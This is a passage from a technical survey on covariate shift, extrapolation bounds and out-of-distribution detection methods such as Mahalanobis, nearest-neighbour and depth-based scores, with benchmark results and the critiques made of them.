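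When training and test inputs both come from the uniform distribution on a $d$-dimensional cube, $\alpha = d$. With 30 dimensions and $\beta = 1$, the rate is $n^{-1/16}$, so halving the squared error takes 65,536 times as much data. Offsetting a moderate shift takes far less data. If no input is more than $b$ times as common in use as in training, the shift has the same effect as dividing the number of training examples by $b$.

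An earlier measure, the transfer exponent of Kpotufe and Martinet, uses the worst ratio of ball masses instead of an average. It can be pessimistic when training data are scarce in only one place. The ball-mass measure can be pessimistic too, because it uses one radius for all inputs. Suppose the training inputs have density $3x^2$ between 0 and 1, so that they thin out near zero, while the test inputs are uniform. The table gives the resulting rates for $\beta = 1$, leaving out constants:

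| Setting or method of analysis | Rate of the squared error | Value at a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform training data, no shift | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0001 |
| Shift, with a radius adapted to each input | $n^{-3/5}$ | 0.00025 |
| Shift, analysed with the ball-mass measure | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Shift, analysed with the transfer exponent | $n^{-2/5}$ | 0.004 |

The adapted radius is small where training points are dense and larger near zero. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, explains that the older theory misses such gains because it allows very irregular distributions, which determine the worst case.

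Zamolodtchikov also points out that the ball-mass measure becomes infinite for unbounded inputs. This can happen even without a shift, when $Q = P$. For a small ball, $P(B(x,h))$ is roughly proportional to the density $p(x)$, so the density cancels and the average becomes an integral of a constant over an infinite space.

The replacement is a "transfer function", $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}[p(X)^{-\gamma}]$, which grows when test inputs fall where training density is low. Let $\gamma^*$ be the value of $\gamma$ below which it stays finite. The squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-\gamma^*}$ or $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, whichever is slower. If training inputs follow an exponential distribution and test inputs follow one with twice the mean, $\gamma^* = 1/2$. With $\beta = 1$ in one dimension, this shift slows the rate from $n^{-2/3}$ to $n^{-1/2}$.

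Adding a small set of labelled examples from the test distribution can reduce error more than the results from either data set alone would suggest. In the same example, again leaving out constants, a million training examples give a squared error of about 0.001, and 10,000 test-distribution examples give 0.002. Using both gives 0.0005, because each set covers inputs where the other has few examples. The theory requires the density to stay roughly constant within a distance of one, which excludes Gaussian inputs.

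### Accurate prediction outside the training domain

All the bounds based on nearby training mass fail if test inputs lie well outside the region that training covers. The usual alternative is a bound that adds a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and that penalty does not shrink as training data accumulate. If the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube and each side grows from 1 to $1 + \delta$ between training and test, the distance is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$.

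Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that the error can still shrink to zero if the target is smooth enough. Their targets are holomorphic, meaning they extend to complex inputs and have a derivative at each one. The values of a holomorphic function in any small region determine it wherever it extends, so we can no longer add a cone as in the general argument above.

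Small errors inside the training range can become large outside it. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1 can reach about 7,560 at $x = 1.5$. Stable extrapolation therefore requires the target to be smooth well beyond the region of interest.

The training inputs are uniform on a cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Test inputs can have any distribution on a box where coordinate $i$ lies between $-\omega_i$ and $\omega_i$, and there can be infinitely many coordinates. The smoothness assumption uses a budget $\varepsilon$ and a number $b_i$ for each coordinate. The target must extend, without exceeding 1 in absolute value, to complex ellipses that reach $\pm a_i$ on the real line (with foci at ±1), for every choice of $a_i \ge 1$ such that

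$$\sum_i b_i (a_i - 1) \le \varepsilon.$$

A small $b_i$ means that the target is very smooth in coordinate $i$. For some $p$ between 0 and 1, the test box must satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i (r_i - 1) < \varepsilon, \qquad r_i = \left( \omega_i + \sqrt{\omega_i^2 - 1} \right)^{2/p - 1},$$

and the products $b_i r_i$ must fall fast enough for the sum of their $p$-th powers to be finite, even after each product is replaced by the largest one from that point on. With high probability, the error anywhere in the box is then at most a constant times

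$$\left( \frac{m}{\log^4 m} \right)^{1 - 1/p}$$

plus a term for noise, where $m$ is the number of training examples. A smaller $p$ gives a faster rate but a smaller permitted box.

For example, if $p = ½$ and the budget is seven times the sum of the $b_i$, each side can be up to 1.25 times as long as in training. The error falls roughly as $1/m$, as it does inside the training cube. In 100 dimensions, a box with sides 1.25 times as long has about five billion times the volume. Almost every point drawn uniformly from it is outside the hull of any training set, however large.

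The sides can even grow without limit as the coordinate index $i$ increases. If $b_i = c\, i^{-4}$ with a small enough $c$, and $\omega_i = \sqrt{i}$, the error falls almost as fast as $m^{-1.25}$, compared with $m^{-3}$ inside the cube. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality" because it relies on each later coordinate mattering less.

They prove the same rates for a specially constructed family of tanh networks, and similar rates for networks that map functions to functions. Both constructions require knowing the test box in advance, but the experiments used ordinary networks without this knowledge. On a standard test function that models a circuit, the error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ inside the training range and as $m^{-0.19}$ in a box 1.3 times as wide. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduced the error about 6-fold inside the training range and 2.4-fold in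 the wider box.

The theory may also be too conservative. For a 32-dimensional function and a polynomial method, it guaranteed improvement only up to 1.343 times the training range, but the error still fell at 1.8 times that range.

Noise limits the accuracy of extrapolation. If every label may be off by $10^{-6}$, the theorem with $p = ½$ guarantees accuracy only to about $10^{-4}$. Holomorphy is also a strong assumption. It holds for the solutions of many physical equations, but not for hard class labels, because they jump at the boundary between classes.

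### How trained networks behave far from the data

Few networks in use meet the conditions of these theorems, but some of their behaviour far from the data is predictable. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a trained two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Such a network can match a target far from the data only if the target is also nearly linear along those directions. In experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear targets well.

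Other activation functions produce different tails. *Exactness at Inference* compares networks trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, the output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, common in language models, level off on only one side. The GELU network's output grew linearly in both directions because some of its units level off on the left and others on the right. At $x = 200$ its output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

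In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text data sets. The more easily a simple classifier could distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction available without seeing the input, such as the average label in regression or the class frequencies in classification. One of the eight data sets is weaker evidence, because its shifted test set contained only reviews that a model had misclassified, and those probably had less confident predictions to begin with.

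Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. The weights there respond mainly to a few directions that training inputs use, and the features of unfamiliar inputs have smaller components in those directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

This shrinkage can make a leverage-based score misleading. If the model has no constant term, halving a feature vector's length without changing its direction divides its leverage by four. An unfamiliar image could then look safer than a familiar one.

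Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated age from pictures of faces, blurring the pictures moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken the uneven texture for wrinkles.

Linear growth and drift towards a constant can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c$, so the output grows linearly along a ray from the origin. Rotating or blurring an image changes its direction, which can move it out of the directions the weights respond to and make the output drift towards a constant. The relation between distance and error therefore depends on the kind of change. Growth along a ray can increase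 the error without limit, while drift towards the average label keeps the squared error near the variance of the labels if the label distribution stays the same.

The drift can be useful if the constant prediction leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is −3.5, so a network that predicts the average rewards abstains. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never a correct answer in their training.

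A more general description of trained networks uses the similarity between gradients. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a 2020 result by Pedro Domingos. Let $\nabla f(x, \theta_t)$ list how the output at $x$ would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters $\theta_t$ at time $t$ in training. The path-kernel account compares two inputs by

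$$K_t(x, x') = \nabla f(x, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla f(x', \theta_t).$$

When training reduces the average loss $\ell$ in infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives the final prediction as

$$f(x, \theta_T) = f(x, \theta_0) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\big(f(x_i, \theta_t), y_i\big)\, dt.$$

Each training example $x_i$ changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its current error and its gradient similarity to $x$, $K_t(x, x_i)$. If this similarity is zero for every training example throughout training, the prediction at $x$ stays at its random starting value. Inputs that are far apart in the input space can still have similar gradients, so Euclidean distance may be a poor measure of which examples influence a prediction.

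For a linear model, the gradient is the feature vector and $K_t$ is the dot product $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, the similarity on which leverage is also based. In a deep network, the gradients change during training, so computing the path kernel requires the parameters from the whole run.

Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training with random batches and to optimizers such as Adam, but their assumptions exclude ReLU networks. They link the error that remains after training to the part of the target that the kernel cannot represent. Measuring that part requires knowing the target, because the formula holds whether the prediction is right or wrong.

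## Tests of whether scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

In practice, most research on position-based scores relies on detection benchmarks. The standard design has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, for example ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. Mix new images from that dataset with images from another dataset that has different classes.
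3. Compute the score for every image.
4. Measure how well the score separates the two groups.

Researchers usually report AUROC, with unfamiliar images as the positive class, or FPR@95. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets 95%. Benchmarks also distinguish near shifts, where unfamiliar images resemble the training classes, from far shifts. In OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, close-up photographs of textures are a far shift from ImageNet.

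This design compares scores fairly, on the same network and images. It does not measure what share of alarms would be correct in use, because that depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A detector that catches every unfamiliar input would still raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) also points out that images from outside ImageNet's own collection process may differ from ImageNet in more than their subjects, and that a detector can exploit those differences. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that most of OpenOOD's unfamiliar datasets contain some pictures of familiar classes, which a good detector should accept.

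A classifier can also be accurate on inputs that a detector correctly flags as unfamiliar. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then tested them on simulated images without the noise. For one network, a nearest-neighbour detector set to flag 1% of familiar images flagged 66% of these clean images, but the network classified 98% of the flagged ones correctly. The detector flagged only 30% of real radar images, even though the network's accuracy across all the real images was lower, at 69%. Among the real images, however, the network was less accurate on the flagged ones (52%) than on the rest (76%).

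### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the class-wise Mahalanobis detector in 2018. In the form that Müller and Hein describe, it works as follows:

1. Pass the training images through the network and record each image's features $\phi(x_i)$ at the last layer before the output.
2. Average the features within each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
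3. Subtract each image's class mean from its features, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

5. Reject the input if $s(x)$ is above the threshold.

Mahalanobis distance treats every class as a Gaussian with its own centre and a shape shared by all classes. A 2021 variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together and subtracts the distance to it from the class distance. Like the likelihood ratios for generative models, the subtraction is meant to cancel variation that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

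The deep k-nearest-neighbour detector, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Rainey and colleagues set out the algorithm:

1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length one.
2. For each of the $n$ vectors, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Sort these distances and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)n$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the share of familiar inputs that the user is willing to reject.
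4. Normalize a new input's features in the same way, and reject it if its k-th nearest training vector is farther away than the threshold.

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so this detector uses only directions. It must store every training vector, which takes about a billion numbers for a million images with 1,024 features each. The Mahalanobis detector needs about 1.5 million numbers for 1,000 classes.

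### Why feature length matters

Müller and Hein found that in many networks, feature vectors from the same class vary more in length than they would if they followed a high-dimensional Gaussian. Draws from a 512-dimensional Gaussian, for example, land in a thin shell, so their lengths are nearly equal. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features, lengths vary widely both within and between classes.

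A shared covariance matrix fits no class well when the classes differ greatly in spread. Suppose two equally large classes have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 along some direction, which gives a shared standard deviation of about 1.46. An unfamiliar input 1.5 from the first class's mean is 3 standard deviations away by that class's own spread, but only 1.03 by the shared one. A familiar member of the second class, 4 from its mean, is 2 standard deviations away by its class's spread, but 2.7 by the shared one. The detector therefore ranks the familiar input as farther from the training data than the unfamiliar one.

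In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes classify plain black images or other simple synthetic patterns as familiar, since such images produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. On 17 tests with such images, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images.

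The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same to each new input. With this change, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, both networks passed all 17 tests. The table gives the average FPR@95 over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar datasets:

| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top answer | 52.7% |
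| k-nearest-neighbour distance, normalized | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalized | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalized (Mahalanobis++) | 34.9% |

For some networks, the change was much larger than average. For one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Normalization made detection slightly worse for three of the 44 networks, including two vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as they would under a Gaussian distribution.

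The length of a feature vector can help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features so that they could plot them, and found that unfamiliar pictures of house numbers gathered near the origin. Normalizing the vectors discards this information. However, an unnormalized Mahalanobis detector may use length the wrong way round, since in networks like SwinV2-B it scores short vectors as familiar.

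### Several layers and rank-weighted depth: TRUSTED

Earlier layers may keep information that the last layer has lost. One way to use it is to fit class means and covariances at several depths, as *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) describes, and then combine the resulting distances using weights. According to Lee and Kang's *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026), the 2018 Mahalanobis method learned one weight per layer from both familiar and unfamiliar images, so each unfamiliar dataset had its own set of weights.

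TRUSTED, the text detector of Colombo and colleagues, uses no unfamiliar examples. It averages a text's feature vectors over all layers before computing any score, which is possible because all layers of a transformer encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, have the same number of features. It then computes the rank-weighted depth of the average among the training texts with the same predicted class, and rejects the text if the depth is too low.

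Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on each of four datasets: film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and questions sorted by type (TREC). The unfamiliar texts came from the other datasets in this group and from four more, including image captions and sentences from a translation corpus. TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 0.970 over 1,440 combinations of encoder, dataset pair, random seed and training checkpoint. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer averaged 0.938, and two scores that use only the classifier's outputs averaged about 0.90. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar texts, TRUSTED wrongly rejected 15.4% of familiar ones and Mahalanobis distance 19.8%.

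The gain of 0.032 does not come from depth alone, as the AUROC for different treatments of the layers shows:

| Score | Last layer only | All layers joined end to end | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

On the last layer alone, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than depth. Using additional layers improved the results for depth but worsened them for Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian describes combined layers poorly. Having too little data to estimate the covariance is probably not the main cause of the decline, because averaging the layers leaves the number of features unchanged, yet it worsened results more than joining them, which multiplies that number.

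The margin also varied with the training data. TRUSTED led by 0.075 on SST-2 and 0.053 on IMDB but only 0.008 on newsgroup posts, and on TREC it trailed, 0.976 to 0.990. Longer fine-tuning generally made detection worse, even though the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting. For RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps, so a test of one checkpoint could have favoured either method. The experiments predate Mahalanobis++ and do not include its version of the distance.

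### Lens depth on image features

There is less evidence for lens depth with Fermat distance. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on two pairs of image datasets, training five networks for each.

For the first pair of datasets, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. Lens depth had an AUROC of 0.971. Mahalanobis distance had 0.942, but they took that figure from an earlier paper instead of computing it on their own networks. Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had 0.943. A likelihood-ratio method that requires two additional generative models had the highest score, 0.994.

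The network for the second pair was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were of house numbers. Lens depth had an AUROC of 0.936. An ensemble of five networks had 0.933, a difference within the variation between runs. A nearest-neighbour detector on the same features as lens depth had 0.926, although the original paper on that method reported 0.959 with its own network. There was no Mahalanobis baseline.

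Nguyen and colleagues also rejected images in order of increasing depth and found that accuracy on the remaining images always rose. However, they counted every house number as an error, and the test set mixed 26,032 house numbers with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier was 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, so overall accuracy started at about 26%. Any score that separates the two datasets would raise it, so the curve again mostly measures detection.

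Both depth methods beat an older form of Mahalanobis distance by about 0.03 in AUROC. For lens depth, this comparison uses one dataset pair and a figure taken from another source.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

With large pretrained encoders, many older benchmarks are close to solved. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes Mahalanobis distance without class labels on the features of DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained on unlabelled images. The average AUROC over nine dataset pairs was 0.984 for the small encoder, 0.990 for the base and 0.994 for the large. On the hardest pair, it rose from 0.864 to 0.923 and then 0.970. On one pair, however, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.983 with a larger encoder.

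Near shifts are still hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They took validation images that a recent relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept those for which their annotators agreed on a specific label outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The 655 images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in how the images were collected.

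One study combined eight classifiers with 21 scores. The best of these combinations, the largest DINOv3 encoder with normalized relative Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. With ResNet-50, the best score accepted 80.2%. Versions of Mahalanobis distance came first for six of the eight classifiers, though sometimes by only two or three points. No combination in the study, including those with models that match images with text, accepted fewer than 51%.

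These images are an extreme case, because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes. They make up about 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, and the training images came from the same process, so the training set probably includes similar mistakes. In that sense the barb comes from the training distribution, and a measure of position could reasonably score it as familiar even though its correct label is not among the classifier's options.

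Detectors' results also vary between fields. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* points to large medical and industrial benchmarks on which many detectors performed very differently than they did in the settings where researchers developed them.

Some of the highest published scores depend on having unfamiliar examples in advance. Lee and Kang tested how much of that advantage carries over to a new dataset. They first ran the usual check, fitting detectors to half of an unfamiliar dataset and testing them on the other half. Then they fitted the same detectors to different unfamiliar datasets and tested them on that same held-out half. Only the second test can show whether a detector has learned to recognise one dataset instead of unfamiliarity in general.

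Their reference score needs no unfamiliar data. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_1, \dots, d_C$ from an input to the $C$ class means, on normalized features, and their average $\bar d$:

$$S = \log \left[ \frac{\min\{d_1, \dots, d_C\}}{\frac{1}{C} \sum_{j=1}^{C} (d_j - \bar d)^2} \right]$$

An input counts as unfamiliar if it is far from every class or if its distances to the classes are too similar. This score beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. The AUROC figures below are averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

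| Detector | ImageNet, same unfamiliar dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same unfamiliar dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear rule fitted to 13 summary statistics | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear rule fitted to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the gain from fitting all the features disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule did worse than the unfitted score. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset caused no such problem. These results therefore do not undermine plain Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, which use no unfamiliar data except perhaps to choose $k$.

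### How new inputs acquire familiar features

A detector in feature space can use only the information that the network's features retain. Suppose a network's only feature is $x_1 + x_2$, and the training inputs include (1, 2) and (2, 1), which both have the feature value 3. The input (−100, 103) is far from the training data in input space but has the same feature value, so no distance, depth or density computed from the feature can distinguish it from those two inputs. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to the input leaves the output unchanged. ReLU units lose further information by turning every negative value into zero.

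Researchers call this loss of distinctions feature collapse. Training a classifier encourages it, because the training objective depends only on telling the training classes apart. The dogs that landed among the cats in the three-class experiment are an example.

The training objective can make scores worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. LogitNorm divides a classifier's output vector by its length during training to reduce overconfidence. Ding and colleagues found that it concentrates the features in a few dominant directions and pulls them towards the origin. On ImageNet, LogitNorm raised the AUROC of softmax confidence (the classifier's probability for its top answer) from 0.852 to 0.915 on far shifts but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.746 on near shifts.

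Ding and colleagues' alternative divides the outputs by the input's average distance to the boundaries between classes. This gave 0.932 on far shifts and 0.769 on near ones. It also improved a nearest-neighbour detector's results on CIFAR-10 from 0.930 to 0.966 on far shifts and from 0.906 to 0.926 on near ones. So some of the information detectors need depends on how the network was trained, and changing the score afterwards cannot recover all of it.

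### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's features to detect unfamiliar inputs is misguided, because those features can be ordinary for a new kind of object or unusual for a familiar one.

One study divides the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts. To estimate how much information the features contain, it trains a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of an unfamiliar dataset, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. The study treats the classifier's remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, this error was still above 5 percentage points of AUROC for the largest encoder in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

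Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The 512-dimensional Gaussian shows why the gain can be so large. Shifting 16 coordinates by one standard deviation raises the squared distance over all 512 by half of its standard deviation. If the detector used only those 16 coordinates, the squared distance would rise by 2.8 of its standard deviations.

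It is hard to know which coordinates to keep. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. Fitting the familiar data more closely does not solve this problem. With ResNet-50 features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as Li and colleagues replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, even though the fit to familiar images got worse.

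Scores based on the classifier's confidence have a different fault, because they measure doubt about which label is right. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one reasonable label because they show several objects. Confidence-based scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a ResNet-50 was often very confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes.

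Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies:

- Combining features with confidence does not help when both fail on the same input.
- Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights does not help either, since more familiar data reduce that uncertainty without making unfamiliar inputs any rarer.
- Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10 points on altered images of familiar classes.
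- Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble what comes later. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

The true irreducible error may be lower than measured, because a linear classifier may miss a boundary that a curved one would find. But Lee and Kang show that a rule fitted to an unfamiliar dataset can score highly by recognising that dataset, so some of the gap between ordinary detectors and Li and colleagues' ideal ones may be impossible to close without knowing the test set in advance. This makes the ideal a poor target, but it supports Li and colleagues' point that the useful features depend on the inputs the detector will receive.

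The best reply is that the argument is strongest for networks trained only to separate the familiar classes. An encoder that learns from a broad collection of images has to represent many other distinctions, such as the one between cats and dogs. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, and the DINOv3 results support this on most dataset pairs. The reply is weaker for inputs closely related to the training classes, where the largest DINOv3 encoder still accepted nearly two-thirds of the mislabelled ImageNet pictures.

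Broad pretraining also makes it less clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that some of the best classifiers in their comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. Those networks may have trained on the same images that the benchmark treats as new. A Mahalanobis score on such an encoder measures closeness to the dataset used to compute the score's means and covariance, which can be a small part of the network's training data.

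## Image classifiers and whether position predicts mistakes

To test whether position predicts mistakes, researchers compare each image's score with the classifier's answer. This is nearly impossible with the convex hull because almost all test images get the same result.

### How many test images fall inside the hull

Balestriero and colleagues passed images through ResNet-18, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. They repeated the count with an untrained ResNet-18 and with random mixtures of the pixels. The table gives the share of test images inside:

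| Images | Pretrained, 10 features | Pretrained, 20 features | Pretrained, 30 features | Untrained, 30 features | Pixel mixtures, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST figures for the pretrained network are imprecise, with a spread of 17 percentage points at 20 features and 12 at 30. The shares can only be lower with all 512 features, because weights that reproduce all of an image's features also reproduce any 30 of them.

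ResNet-18 labels most ImageNet test images correctly, so nearly all the images it gets right are outside the hull. Training the network does not bring the images inside. With 30 features, 1% of the images are inside the hull when the features come from the trained network, compared with 22% when the features are random mixtures of pixels, even though the trained features are far more useful for classification.

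Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far outside the images are. The distance from an image $x$ to the hull is

$$\min_{w} \Big\lVert x - \sum_i w_i x_i \Big\rVert, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0.$$

Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull of its training set in pixel space. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's greatest width of 13,621. For comparison, two CIFAR-10 training images are 4,838 units apart on average. The nearest point of the hull was typically a blend of a few training images (26 in one case), and moving a test image there visibly changed the object it showed. All the CIFAR-10 test images were still outside the hull when images were represented by the 64 features of a trained ResNet's last layer.

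Yousefzadeh concludes that classifying these images requires moderate extrapolation. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* builds on this with a narrower definition of extrapolation, in which an input lies outside the hull but within the scope of the training data.

Distance to a hull can be informative even when membership in it is not. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment that described MNIST digits by 100 wavelet coefficients, which record patterns at different scales. Classifying test images by their distances to the hulls of the ten digit classes gave the correct label more than 98.5% of the time. But the experiment used distance to build a classifier and did not test whether distance predicts another classifier's errors.

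### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that test images fall outside the hull of the network's activations but argues that the activations are the wrong coordinates. Suppose two units respond to an object's position along a line, each most strongly at a different place. A position between two training positions is inside their hull on the line. But the two activations trace a curve as the object moves, so the activations for the middle position do not lie on the straight segment between those for the training positions.

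To find better coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it:

1. Train a classifier on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and record the 128 activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct those activations through a narrow layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.
3. Replace the activations of the test images with their reconstructions, leave the rest of the classifier unchanged, and measure its accuracy.
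4. Find the narrowest layer that preserves accuracy, and test hull membership in the space of that layer.

This procedure recovered the true number of dimensions on artificial data with ten Gaussian classes. Accuracy matched the original network's once the narrow layer had as many units as the space containing the class centres had dimensions.

For the real classifiers, 8 units, and sometimes 4, were enough to preserve accuracy. More accurate networks needed fewer units. In these small spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull, so the networks were interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

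The number of dimensions is low partly because the task has only ten classes. The classifier's answer depends only on nine differences between its ten class scores, so nine combinations of the 128 activations are enough to reproduce every answer. A classifier with 1,000 classes might need many more.

Hull membership does little to rank test images when the hull contains nearly all of them or almost none. For 50,000 training points drawn from a standard Gaussian, the half-space that determines a typical point's depth contains on average about 117 of them in 8 dimensions, 1.6 in 16 and 0.001 in 30. Hull membership therefore varies much between new points only in around 16 dimensions.

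Bonnasse-Gahot's 16-unit autoencoders happened to fall in this range, with about half of the test images inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether hull membership predicts correct answers. The test used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the classifier was right from the distance to the nearest training point, hull membership, and the interaction between the two.

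Distance from the training data contributed most to predicting mistakes, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. For fully connected networks on MNIST, being inside the hull also raised the chance of a correct answer, but this effect was not reliable across other networks, data sets and distances. Correctly classified images were closer to the training data than misclassified ones both inside and outside the hull. In the original 128 activations, this difference was larger for more accurate networks.

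Only the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern for some distances. Bonnasse-Gahot points out that these networks were quite inaccurate. If distance is informative only when the features are good, it may be least useful for inaccurate classifiers, whose users most need a warning.

The evidence also comes only from small networks with ten classes. One of the distances tested was to the nearest training image of the correct class, which requires knowing the class of a new image in advance. The regression left out the classifier's confidence, so it does not show whether distance adds any information beyond confidence. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the hull tests on large pretrained models.

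### Similarity to training images in CLIP

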